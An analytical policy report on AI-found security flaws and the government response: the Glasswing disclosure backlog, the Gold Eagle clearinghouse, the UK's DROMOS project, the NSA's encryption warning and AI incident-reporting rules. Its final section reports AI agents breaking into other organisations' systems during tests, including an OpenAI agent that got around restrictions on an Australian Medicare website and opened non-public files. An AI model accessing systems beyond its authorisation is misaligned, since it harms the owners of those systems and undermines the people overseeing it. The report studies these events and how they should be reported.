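| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had agreed to receive without prior checks. A typical serious flaw took two weeks to patch, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. The company also pointed out that most of the flaws were still within the 90-day period, so timing partly explained the low number of patches in May.

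Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Some details have since appeared in Anthropic's disclosure ledger. Garrity (2026) examined the ledger for the security company VulnCheck in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings and had reported fewer than 10% of them to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, but Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity couldn't explain the difference.

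Total findings had grown by only 14% since May, so most of the backlog was months old. At roughly 500 reports a month, Anthropic would need almost four years to report the rest. It may never need to report them all, because many are minor and some will turn out to be false, but others can still find these flaws while they remain unreported.

Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of assessed findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is probably too harsh, since a maintainer can dismiss a bad report in an afternoon but may need weeks to fix a real flaw. His evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. An operator who relied on Claude's ratings would treat almost every finding as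 urgent.

Organizations fix flaws faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. OpenAI has tried to automate more of the work for other people's code. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes a run that found and validated 948 flaws in Linux, the open-source operating system, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. A maintainer still has to check that a machine-written patch doesn't break anything, but that should take less time than starting from a report with no patch.

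### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse was to prevent duplicate scanning, validate flaws, and coordinate repairs and patch distribution. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

The order doesn't explain why the Treasury leads. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) noted that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos and that the Treasury already works closely with them. But other industries use the same software as banks, and the Treasury has little experience coordinating repairs to it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure company Luta Security, said researchers and software makers had built decades of trust with CERT/CC and worked closely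 with CISA, while the Treasury had no such relationships.

CISA does most of the publicly visible work. Gold Eagle's software collects and validates vulnerability reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that qualify then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate disclosure. The order gives the NSA only a consulting role, and the government has published little about what that involves. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the administration hadn't specified who would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

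The White House said that open-source groups and infrastructure companies had helped to build Gold Eagle, but didn't name them. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that an official told reporters the work would use Mythos. The White House also said that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no numbers. No count of repaired flaws appears to have been published by early December. Moussouris had urged the Treasury to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody would know whether the scheme had helped.

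Companies have reasons not to report flaws. A lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank reporting a flaw in its own systems could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, advised companies to check whether a 2015 law on sharing threat information would protect them, and said the law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

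Staffing is a more basic problem. Moussouris said CERT/CC couldn't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Her company, Luta Security, compared a clearinghouse that can't process reports to "an organism without a digestive system". A large store of unrepaired flaws would also attract spies and criminals. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the code security company Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead.

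Gold Eagle could still be useful if it focuses on a few tasks that companies can't do alone. The government knows which industries hostile states are targeting and can tell a small utility which of 50 patches to install first. Industry groups have already set up at least three coordination projects, so another one for general report collection is probably unnecessary.

### Project DROMOS in Britain

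The British government began by checking its own code for flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, ran weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations scanned public code with frontier models. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the sessions produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each before staff costs. According to techUK, the NCSC's annual review describes similar work under the name Project DROMOS.

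One team passed each set of code through six AI agents, each challenging the work of the one before, and then had a person check every line. Another started with conventional scanners and asked a model to link separate faults into a possible attack. The most serious example was in the automation behind a key digital service. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed code change, and the government's system would run them.

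By December, the UK government's AI trial had covered 18 departments and found more than 1,300 security flaws. A spokesperson said that staff had fixed every critical one and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of them, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. Moise (2026), in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie*, cited parliamentary papers that put the total at 1,352, across 548 code repositories and two pilots. The government has added £24 million to expand the work.

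This looks much better than Glasswing's record, but the task was easier. The departments owned the code, so they didn't have to persuade overworked volunteers to fix it. The first pilot also covered only public code, which had passed checks before publication. Old private systems may contain worse flaws and be harder to repair.

### Who decides whether to keep a flaw

In 2017, the United States published its rules for equities decisions, which are decisions about whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. GCHQ published Britain's rules in 2018.

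| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board from ten departments and agencies, including Defense (with the NSA), the CIA, Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce | Technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, then a GCHQ board for harder cases |
| What they weigh | Risk to users, value for intelligence and police work, harm to business, relations with allies | Whether a fix is possible, value for intelligence, risk to users |
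| Starting point | Disclose unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw | Disclose unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw |
| Review of kept flaws | Every year | At least every year |
| Published figures | A yearly count of flaws disclosed | No regular count |

The NSA provides the American board's secretariat. In Britain, the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process. This gives the defensive side strong influence, but the NCSC is still part of GCHQ.

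The American government reported disclosing 39 software flaws to their makers in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. It doesn't publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell what share it disclosed. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. A flaw it exploited for three years before telling the maker would still count as disclosed.

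### When the agency also sees the models early

The NSA could use its early access to an unreleased model to search common software for flaws while few defenders have an equally good tool. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but the rules on how agencies may use the models remain unpublished.

Even a test done in good faith can uncover exploitable flaws, because testers sometimes try a model on real software. The American equities rules allow agreements with private companies, including non-disclosure agreements, to limit what the government discloses. A badly written access agreement could therefore keep a flaw from the software's maker without the board deciding to withhold it. An AI developer could prevent this by requiring testers, as a condition of access, to report every flaw they find to the software's maker within, say, 14 days.

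The volume of findings creates another loophole. The equities board considers known vulnerabilities, and an AI finding arguably isn't one until somebody has validated it. If an agency's model produces 5,000 findings and its staff check 500, the other 4,500 stay unrepaired and available for use, though nobody has formally decided to keep them. The simplest remedy would be to send unchecked findings to the software's maker after a fixed period. This would add to the maker's workload, so the agency should probably have to pay for some of the checking.

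Reports to Gold Eagle raise a similar concern, because outsiders don't know whether the NSA can read them before a fix exists. CERT/CC's usual policy is to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker has fixed them, which limits the risk because nobody could keep a flaw secret for years. Under the American rules, flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure are also exempt from the board's review. A public statement that intelligence staff can't search reports of unfixed flaws would be an easy way to reassure companies.

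DROMOS creates less of a conflict, since GCHQ gains nothing from a security flaw in a British government website. The exception would be a flaw in an open-source component that foreign governments also use.

### Whether others will find it too

Officials keep flaws secret mainly because some intelligence is hard to get any other way. Exploiting a flaw in a phone used by a terrorist group, or in a hostile state's military network, may reveal an attack in time to stop it. If the agency disclosed the flaw, other states would keep using the flaws they had. An agency may also reasonably keep a flaw secret if almost nobody in its own country uses the affected equipment.

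Critics answer that keeping a flaw secret protects nobody for long if others can find it. Estimates of how often that happens varied widely even before today's models. Ablon and Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders found about 5.7% of a private collection of zero-days each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, using other data, put the yearly rate at 15–20%. At these rates, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within three years would range from about 16% to 49%.

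AI should raise the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, because many people can now run similar models on the same code. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of those patches may have been accidental, but they appeared within only months. Others may be less likely to find the flaws an agency holds if those flaws are in rare equipment or are difficult for models to find.

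A yearly review has become too slow, whatever the answer to that question. If others had a 2% chance each week of finding a flaw, they would have a 65% chance of finding it before its first annual review, but only about an 8% chance if the review came after four weeks. In 2014, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, publicly defended keeping some flaws secret. Daniel (2026) now argues in *After the Flood* that the expected surge in flaws found by AI requires changes to the American process.

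### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rule also applies to foreign companies that sell these products in China. It restricts publication before a fix is ready and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. In the United States and Britain, the equities rules cover flaws that the government obtains itself, and most companies have no general duty to report unfixed flaws to the government. Since September 2026, the EU has required makers to report flaws quickly, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

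A central list could help China warn its own operators, which is a legitimate purpose. The concern is that intelligence agencies may also read it. A 2023 Atlantic Council study by Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shared reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had said in 2022 that Chinese state groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the rule's first full year in effect.

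This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Chinese groups were already skilled at finding zero-days, and I know of no public case linking a particular company's report to a particular attack. The pressure to report is better documented. In late 2021, Alibaba's cloud division reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, to its developers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly told the government too.

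AI would make the rule more valuable to an intelligence service. A software maker that scans its products with a strong model might have to report hundreds of flaws within two days, long before it could fix them. Western companies have begun to treat such reporting rules as a security risk. After attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint in 2025, Microsoft investigated whether its early-warning programme for security firms had leaked. It then stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China.

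## Warning about encryption without publishing the details

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned of discoveries of weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption but did not publish the details. Such a weakness is harder to deal with than a flaw in a single program, which its maker can usually patch. It affects every product that uses the same encryption method, and replacing the method everywhere takes years.

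The NSA said AI companies had privately told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. The agency didn't identify the companies or the algorithms at risk, as Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*. It also didn't explain what an attacker could do with the discoveries.

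No details appear to have come out by 3 December. According to Arab News, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the world's web traffic, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he couldn't give all the details yet.

### Public keys and stored messages

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret while others listen. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Finding the primes is easy for a small number such as 3,233, which is 53 times 61. A typical RSA key uses a number with 617 digits, and no publicly known method could factor it on ordinary computers in a useful time. Elliptic-curve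 systems rely on a different mathematical problem and use much shorter keys.

A browser uses public keys to agree on a temporary secret with a website, then encrypts the traffic with a faster method. Software makers use public-key systems for digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update is genuine. Someone who broke such a system could read private messages or pass off malicious software as an official update.

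A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve systems, but nobody is known to have built one. In 2024 NIST published standards meant to withstand such a machine. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position. This is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions.

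Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them if someone later breaks the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA said that adversaries were already doing it. Digital signatures don't carry the same risk, because an attacker who learns to forge them in 2038 can't use them to install malicious software in 2027.

### A significant threat, but not an immediate and widespread one

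The NSA said that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, it joined CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director in stating that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly.

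The two descriptions may concern different time spans. An attacker may be unable to read anyone's messages today, but messages recorded today may become readable while they are still sensitive. The NSA was also advising military and intelligence networks, where secrets must be kept for decades, whereas the joint statement also addressed banks, hospitals and energy companies. This reading would make the statements consistent, but the agencies have not explained how they fit together.

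The joint statement denies only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It does not exclude an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one that is years away.

Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA, in its technical guidance, told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used for websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. The agency didn't say that anyone had broken these methods. For systems that can't yet move to post-quantum methods, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

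This would be poor advice if an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers. By NIST's estimates of key strength, breaking a 3,072-bit key with the best publicly known method takes about 65,000 times as much work as breaking the common 2,048-bit key. If the work needed with a new method grew only with the cube of the key's length, the longer key, which is 1.5 times as long, would take only about 3.4 times as much work to break.

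The stopgap is therefore some evidence, though not strong, against a general collapse of RSA. The NSA already required 3,072-bit keys in its older rules for classified systems and may simply have repeated them. If it had dropped the advice, readers would also have inferred that RSA was no longer secure.

### Anthropic's result of 30 November

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a discovery about lattices. No official has linked the two, and a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA's advice also suggests this, because the agency still wants organisations to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two algorithms that Anthropic's result concerns.

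Unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude model produced the findings, which the company published in four papers. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the mathematical problems behind the two standards, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers, saw the papers before publication. It said the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the weakest approved versions of the standards (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is a 1 followed by about 80 zeros.

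Anthropic said the new method is much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes used in practice. It is faster only for keys far larger than anyone needs. The panel found no new way for ordinary computers to break widely used lattice encryption. It also found no better quantum attack on "unstructured" lattices, which lack the repeating patterns that keep keys small in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Free Press Journal reported that Christopher Peikert, a panel member, thought unstructured designs looked more secure as a result.

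Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. This check confirmed that the proofs establish formal versions of the papers' claims, but only AI models had compared those versions with the papers. A proof could therefore be valid but establish something slightly different from what the paper claims. The panel called its view an initial assessment and expected researchers to make the attack more efficient.

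None of this is a reason to delay leaving RSA. Daniele Micciancio, another member of the panel, pointed out that a company that stopped its migration would keep using a system that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. The panel recommended combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them. Many organisations already do this. ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm.

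On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. This is useful to organisations choosing a replacement, but NIST based its statement on the published research and gave no judgement on the discoveries behind the NSA's warning.

### How soon a migration has to finish

A rule associated with the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca helps organisations judge whether they are migrating fast enough. They add the years their data must stay secret to the years the migration will take. If the total exceeds the years until the old method fails, some of their data will be exposed.

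Suppose that migration takes five years, data must stay secret for ten, and the old method fails in year 12. A message sent three years from now must stay secret until year 13, but anyone who recorded it can read it a year earlier. Only messages sent before year 2 are safe, and the organisation goes on using the old method until year 5, so everything it sends in those three years will be exposed.

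| Data must stay secret for | Migration takes | Old method fails in | Messages exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | Year 12 | Those sent between years 2 and 5 |
| 10 years | 2 years | Year 12 | None |
| 10 years | 5 years | Year 9 | All those sent during the migration, and in the year before it |
| 1 year | 9 years | Year 12 | None |

The calculation assumes that the organisation switches everything at the end. If it moved its most sensitive traffic in the first two years, it could avoid the exposure without finishing any sooner.

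AI makes the third column less certain. If a discovery brings the failure forward by three years, another three years of messages are exposed, including some the organisation has already sent, and no upgrade can protect a message that a spy has already copied. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, told CBS News that stolen data was now "on an even tighter clock than before". NIST said it was urgent for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

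The calculation is different for equipment. Suppose a power company buys a controller next year that will run for 15 years, and its chip can check updates only with an old signature method. If the method fails in year 12, attackers could install their own software on the controller for its last four years. That is why the NSA emphasized firmware (the software built into a device) so heavily and told buyers to ask for quantum-resistant protection before they order. It also told operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

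### American and British deadlines

In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the government's migration. Press accounts conflict on the deadline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin reported that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must protect their most important systems earlier. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* also gave 2035 as the final date. The table uses Matishak and Martin's version because it is more detailed and would explain the 2030 date.

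| | US federal agencies | UK organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the deadlines | Executive Order 14412 | NCSC guidance |
| Most important systems | 2030 for agreeing on keys, 2031 for signatures | Start of 2031 |
| Everything else | 2035 | 2035 |
| Binding? | Yes, on the agencies | No |

The day after the warning, Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reported that the NCSC also wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028. The two countries' dates are nearly the same. The main difference is that an American agency has been ordered to meet them, while a British company can decline. The earliest deadline is 1 January 2027, when the rule on new purchases for US national security systems takes effect.

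The American order sets the deadline for keys a year before the one for signatures, which makes sense because messages stored now can be decrypted later. But its dates don't remove the risk. Suppose that data must stay secret for ten years and the old method fails at the end of 2038. An important system that switches at the end of 2030 would expose two years of messages, and one that waits until the end of 2035 would expose seven. An organisation with secrets that last this long should therefore treat the official dates as the latest it could responsibly finish, even if its government considers the system low priority.

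Few small businesses have such secrets. Daniel Gardham, who lectures in secure systems at the University of Surrey, said that 2035 might be fine for "a small bakery down the road". His view is consistent with the rule as long as the bakery's data stops being sensitive within a year or two.

The European Union and its member states have agreed to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030. In March, well before the warning, Google set a 2029 deadline because it was concerned about quantum computers.

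### Support from companies and calm from London

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement on the day of the warning, saying that they "strongly support" the government's advice and were helping other organisations to follow it, according to Tom's Guide's *NSA delivers bombshell warning over ‘significant threat’ to online safety*. These fierce rivals rarely sign anything together, and between them they run much of the internet's cloud computing and make most of its browsers. Their support is good evidence that the migration is worth doing, but little evidence of the size of the discovery, because most of them were already migrating.

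The British government agreed with the advice but kept its timetable. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that nobody had attacked anything or stolen any data, and that there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption. The public only had to keep their devices up to date, since banks, phone makers and browser companies would make the changes. Richard Horne of the NCSC told organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most others.

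Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, was less reassuring, saying "it cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. The statement is true, but it gives a bank little to act on.

The warning itself surprised cryptographers. Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University called it "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Filippo Valsorda, who develops cryptographic software, said it was "not business as usual". Neither claimed to know what prompted it. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, thought it would take a miracle for all of today's cryptography to survive AI unscathed, a prediction compatible with almost any discovery, including a minor one.

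### Rumours before and after

Speculation had begun in November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traced part of it to a comment on Aaronson's blog on 24 November. He wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor numbers, but didn't know how much to believe them. Four days later, an app developer claimed to have heard that an AI company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. The companies kept quiet, and Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, said their silence had made the situation "a clown show".

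Anthropic's papers briefly quieted the rumours because they didn't concern RSA. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to have kept such a harmless result secret for so long. The NSA's warning then revived the rumours. Tangermann (2026) ran the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. The NSA had not said this, and the article itself acknowledged that no AI company had announced such a break.

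Cryptocurrency investors had good reason to worry, because Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quoted the investor Nic Carter, who offered two explanations. Either a company had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack RSA or elliptic curves, or the NSA was generally concerned about the claims about lattices. Carter pointed out that the agency still recommended lattice-based methods, which makes his second explanation look weaker. Nobody outside the small group with access to the details could test the first explanation.

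### What secrecy protected and what it cost

Keeping the method itself secret was probably right. The usual 90-day deadline for software flaws wouldn't work, because nobody could replace the encryption in every bank and power station in that time. Publication would also be irreversible, and it would help anyone who has a store of recorded encrypted messages. Secrecy gives defenders more time if the method is already practical, and delays people who would try to improve it if it isn't yet.

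That protection may not last, because other researchers can use similar models on the same problems, and they know from the warning that there is something to find. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told his staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption in case a breakthrough did great damage, but a hostile state has no reason to do the same.

Withholding the details makes it harder for organisations to decide what to replace first. For example, a bank might have 500 systems and be able to upgrade 100 a year. If 100 of the systems use the weakened method and the bank knows which method it is, it can replace them all in the first year. If it doesn't know and works in random order, it will replace about 20 of them that year, and the last may wait until the fifth. The NSA told operators to rank their systems by other measures, such as how sensitive the data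 is and how hard the equipment is to update. These are sensible, but they can't make up for not knowing which algorithm is weak.

The bank would need to replace all 500 systems eventually because of quantum computers, so little of its effort would be wasted. Secrecy mostly affects the order of the work and how urgently the bank's directors treat it. A security manager who asks for millions of pounds has to justify the request with a threat that officials call significant but won't describe. Officials also say the threat isn't immediate and widespread. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warned that infrastructure operators and others with few resources might lack the money and staff to keep up.

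Officials reduced the harm of withholding the details by briefing some companies privately. If Cloudflare and the browser makers know what to fix, they can protect millions of websites and users who never hear about the problem. The administration also promised to give infrastructure providers the information they needed, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). That would help a large bank, but a regional hospital with its own old equipment is less likely to get a briefing.

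The history of encryption gives outsiders reasons both to trust the NSA and to doubt it. In the 1970s the agency helped shape DES, an American encryption standard designed by IBM, and neither organization explained some of the design choices. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Academic researchers later rediscovered a powerful attack and found that those choices had made DES resistant to it. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a short key, which made DES easier for a wealthy agency to break by trying every key.

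The NSA still has the same conflict of interest, but in this case it publicly told everyone to abandon the older methods, and foreign governments can follow that advice. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weakness would have had good reason to say nothing.

The agencies could have said, without revealing the method, whether the discoveries affect RSA, elliptic curves or something else, whether an attack needs a quantum computer, and whether longer keys help. Each answer would also narrow an attacker's search, so there is a case for briefing the main software makers first and publishing the answers a few weeks later. But withholding them becomes harder to justify as rumours spread, because attackers can use AI models to investigate every possibility at once, while a hospital has to choose which machine to replace next.

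## Reporting incidents caused by AI agents

In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into other people's computer systems during developers' tests. After a criminal break-in, the owner has to work out what happened without the intruder's help. In these cases the developers had detailed records of what their models did, but hardly any law required them to tell the owners, who may not have known that anything happened.

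A government first needs to know which system the model entered, when, and what it read or changed, so that the owner can fix the weakness before an attacker uses it. It also needs to know who is affected, including other organisations that run the same software, and whether the intrusion has stopped, because the model may still be running or may have left something behind. Investigators need evidence such as the model's logs, its instructions and the exact version involved. They can use the system owner's logs to check the developer's account independently, but many organisations delete their logs after a few months, so these may be gone by the time a late report arrives.

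### The Medicare breach by its dates

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

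| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and take the website offline | 88 |
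| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts put the gap between the breach and the email at 84 days because they use the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The website remained vulnerable to the same attack for 88 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least the last 34 days.

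The email covered most of what the agency needed. OpenAI described what its model had done, said it had found no evidence of access to personal information or of continuing access, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the company sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. The company had known of the incident for about three weeks by then, though it isn't clear whether Altman had.

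The government was also slow to pass on the news. Services Australia told the ASD, the country's signals intelligence agency, on the day it confirmed the flaw, but the AI Safety Institute heard four days later, after a minister's representative asked whether anyone had involved it. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact, which was a fair description of the data but did not reflect that an AI agent had broken into a government website on its own, the first such case known in Australia.

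### The October hearing and the November review

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff chose the inbox because they had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts.

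Checking the facts is a good reason to delay a public announcement, but a poor one to delay telling the affected system's owner. Services Australia could examine its own servers, and it confirmed the flaw four days after its staff saw the email. OpenAI had spent at least 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", as it put it in a statement reported in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

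Early accounts can also be wrong. When Albanese announced the breach, the government believed the agent had visited three other websites, and Marles said those visits appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. Kwon said that the company now monitored models in real time during training, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours.

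*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The company said the work cost more than $500,000 a day and that it had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases. A year of review at OpenAI's rate would cost more than $180 million. A small developer couldn't pay that, but it would also have far fewer records to search.

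On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies but withheld the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three of them: the government should consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time, legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Ministers also plan an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Nobody has yet defined "rapidly", and the legislation is due in 2027.

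OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. Head Topics reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no law, but that is less certain. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken, and Albanese didn't answer directly when a reporter asked about it in November. Australia's main hacking offences generally require a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, which is hard to prove when a model acted against its developer's wishes. The proposed offence would avoid that difficulty because it would depend on what the company did to prevent the harm.

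### Which reporting rules would have applied

The table tests several rules against the Medicare breach, assuming that OpenAI learned of it on 12 August.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Deadline in this case | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Developer to the state's emergency services office | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 27 August | Probably not |
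| EU code of practice | Developer to the AI Office and national authorities | Awareness that its model was involved | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 17 August, as a serious cyber breach | Arguable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the state | Learning of a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 August | No, it starts in January 2027 |
| Australia's privacy law | Holder of personal data to the privacy regulator and the people affected | Suspicion of a serious breach of personal data | 30 days to assess it, then prompt notice | None | No, on the evidence so far |
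| US infrastructure reporting law of 2022 | Operator to CISA | Reasonable belief that a major incident has occurred | 72 hours | None | No, the victim was Australian |

California defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 serious casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that reads files on a statistics website falls well below these thresholds.

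The European code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the code, and the Commission's power to enforce the underlying law began on 2 August. But it is debatable whether opening aggregate statistics and internal file names counts as a "serious" breach, particularly when the website is in Australia. Even a report made on time would have gone to European officials, who might not have told the Australian government.

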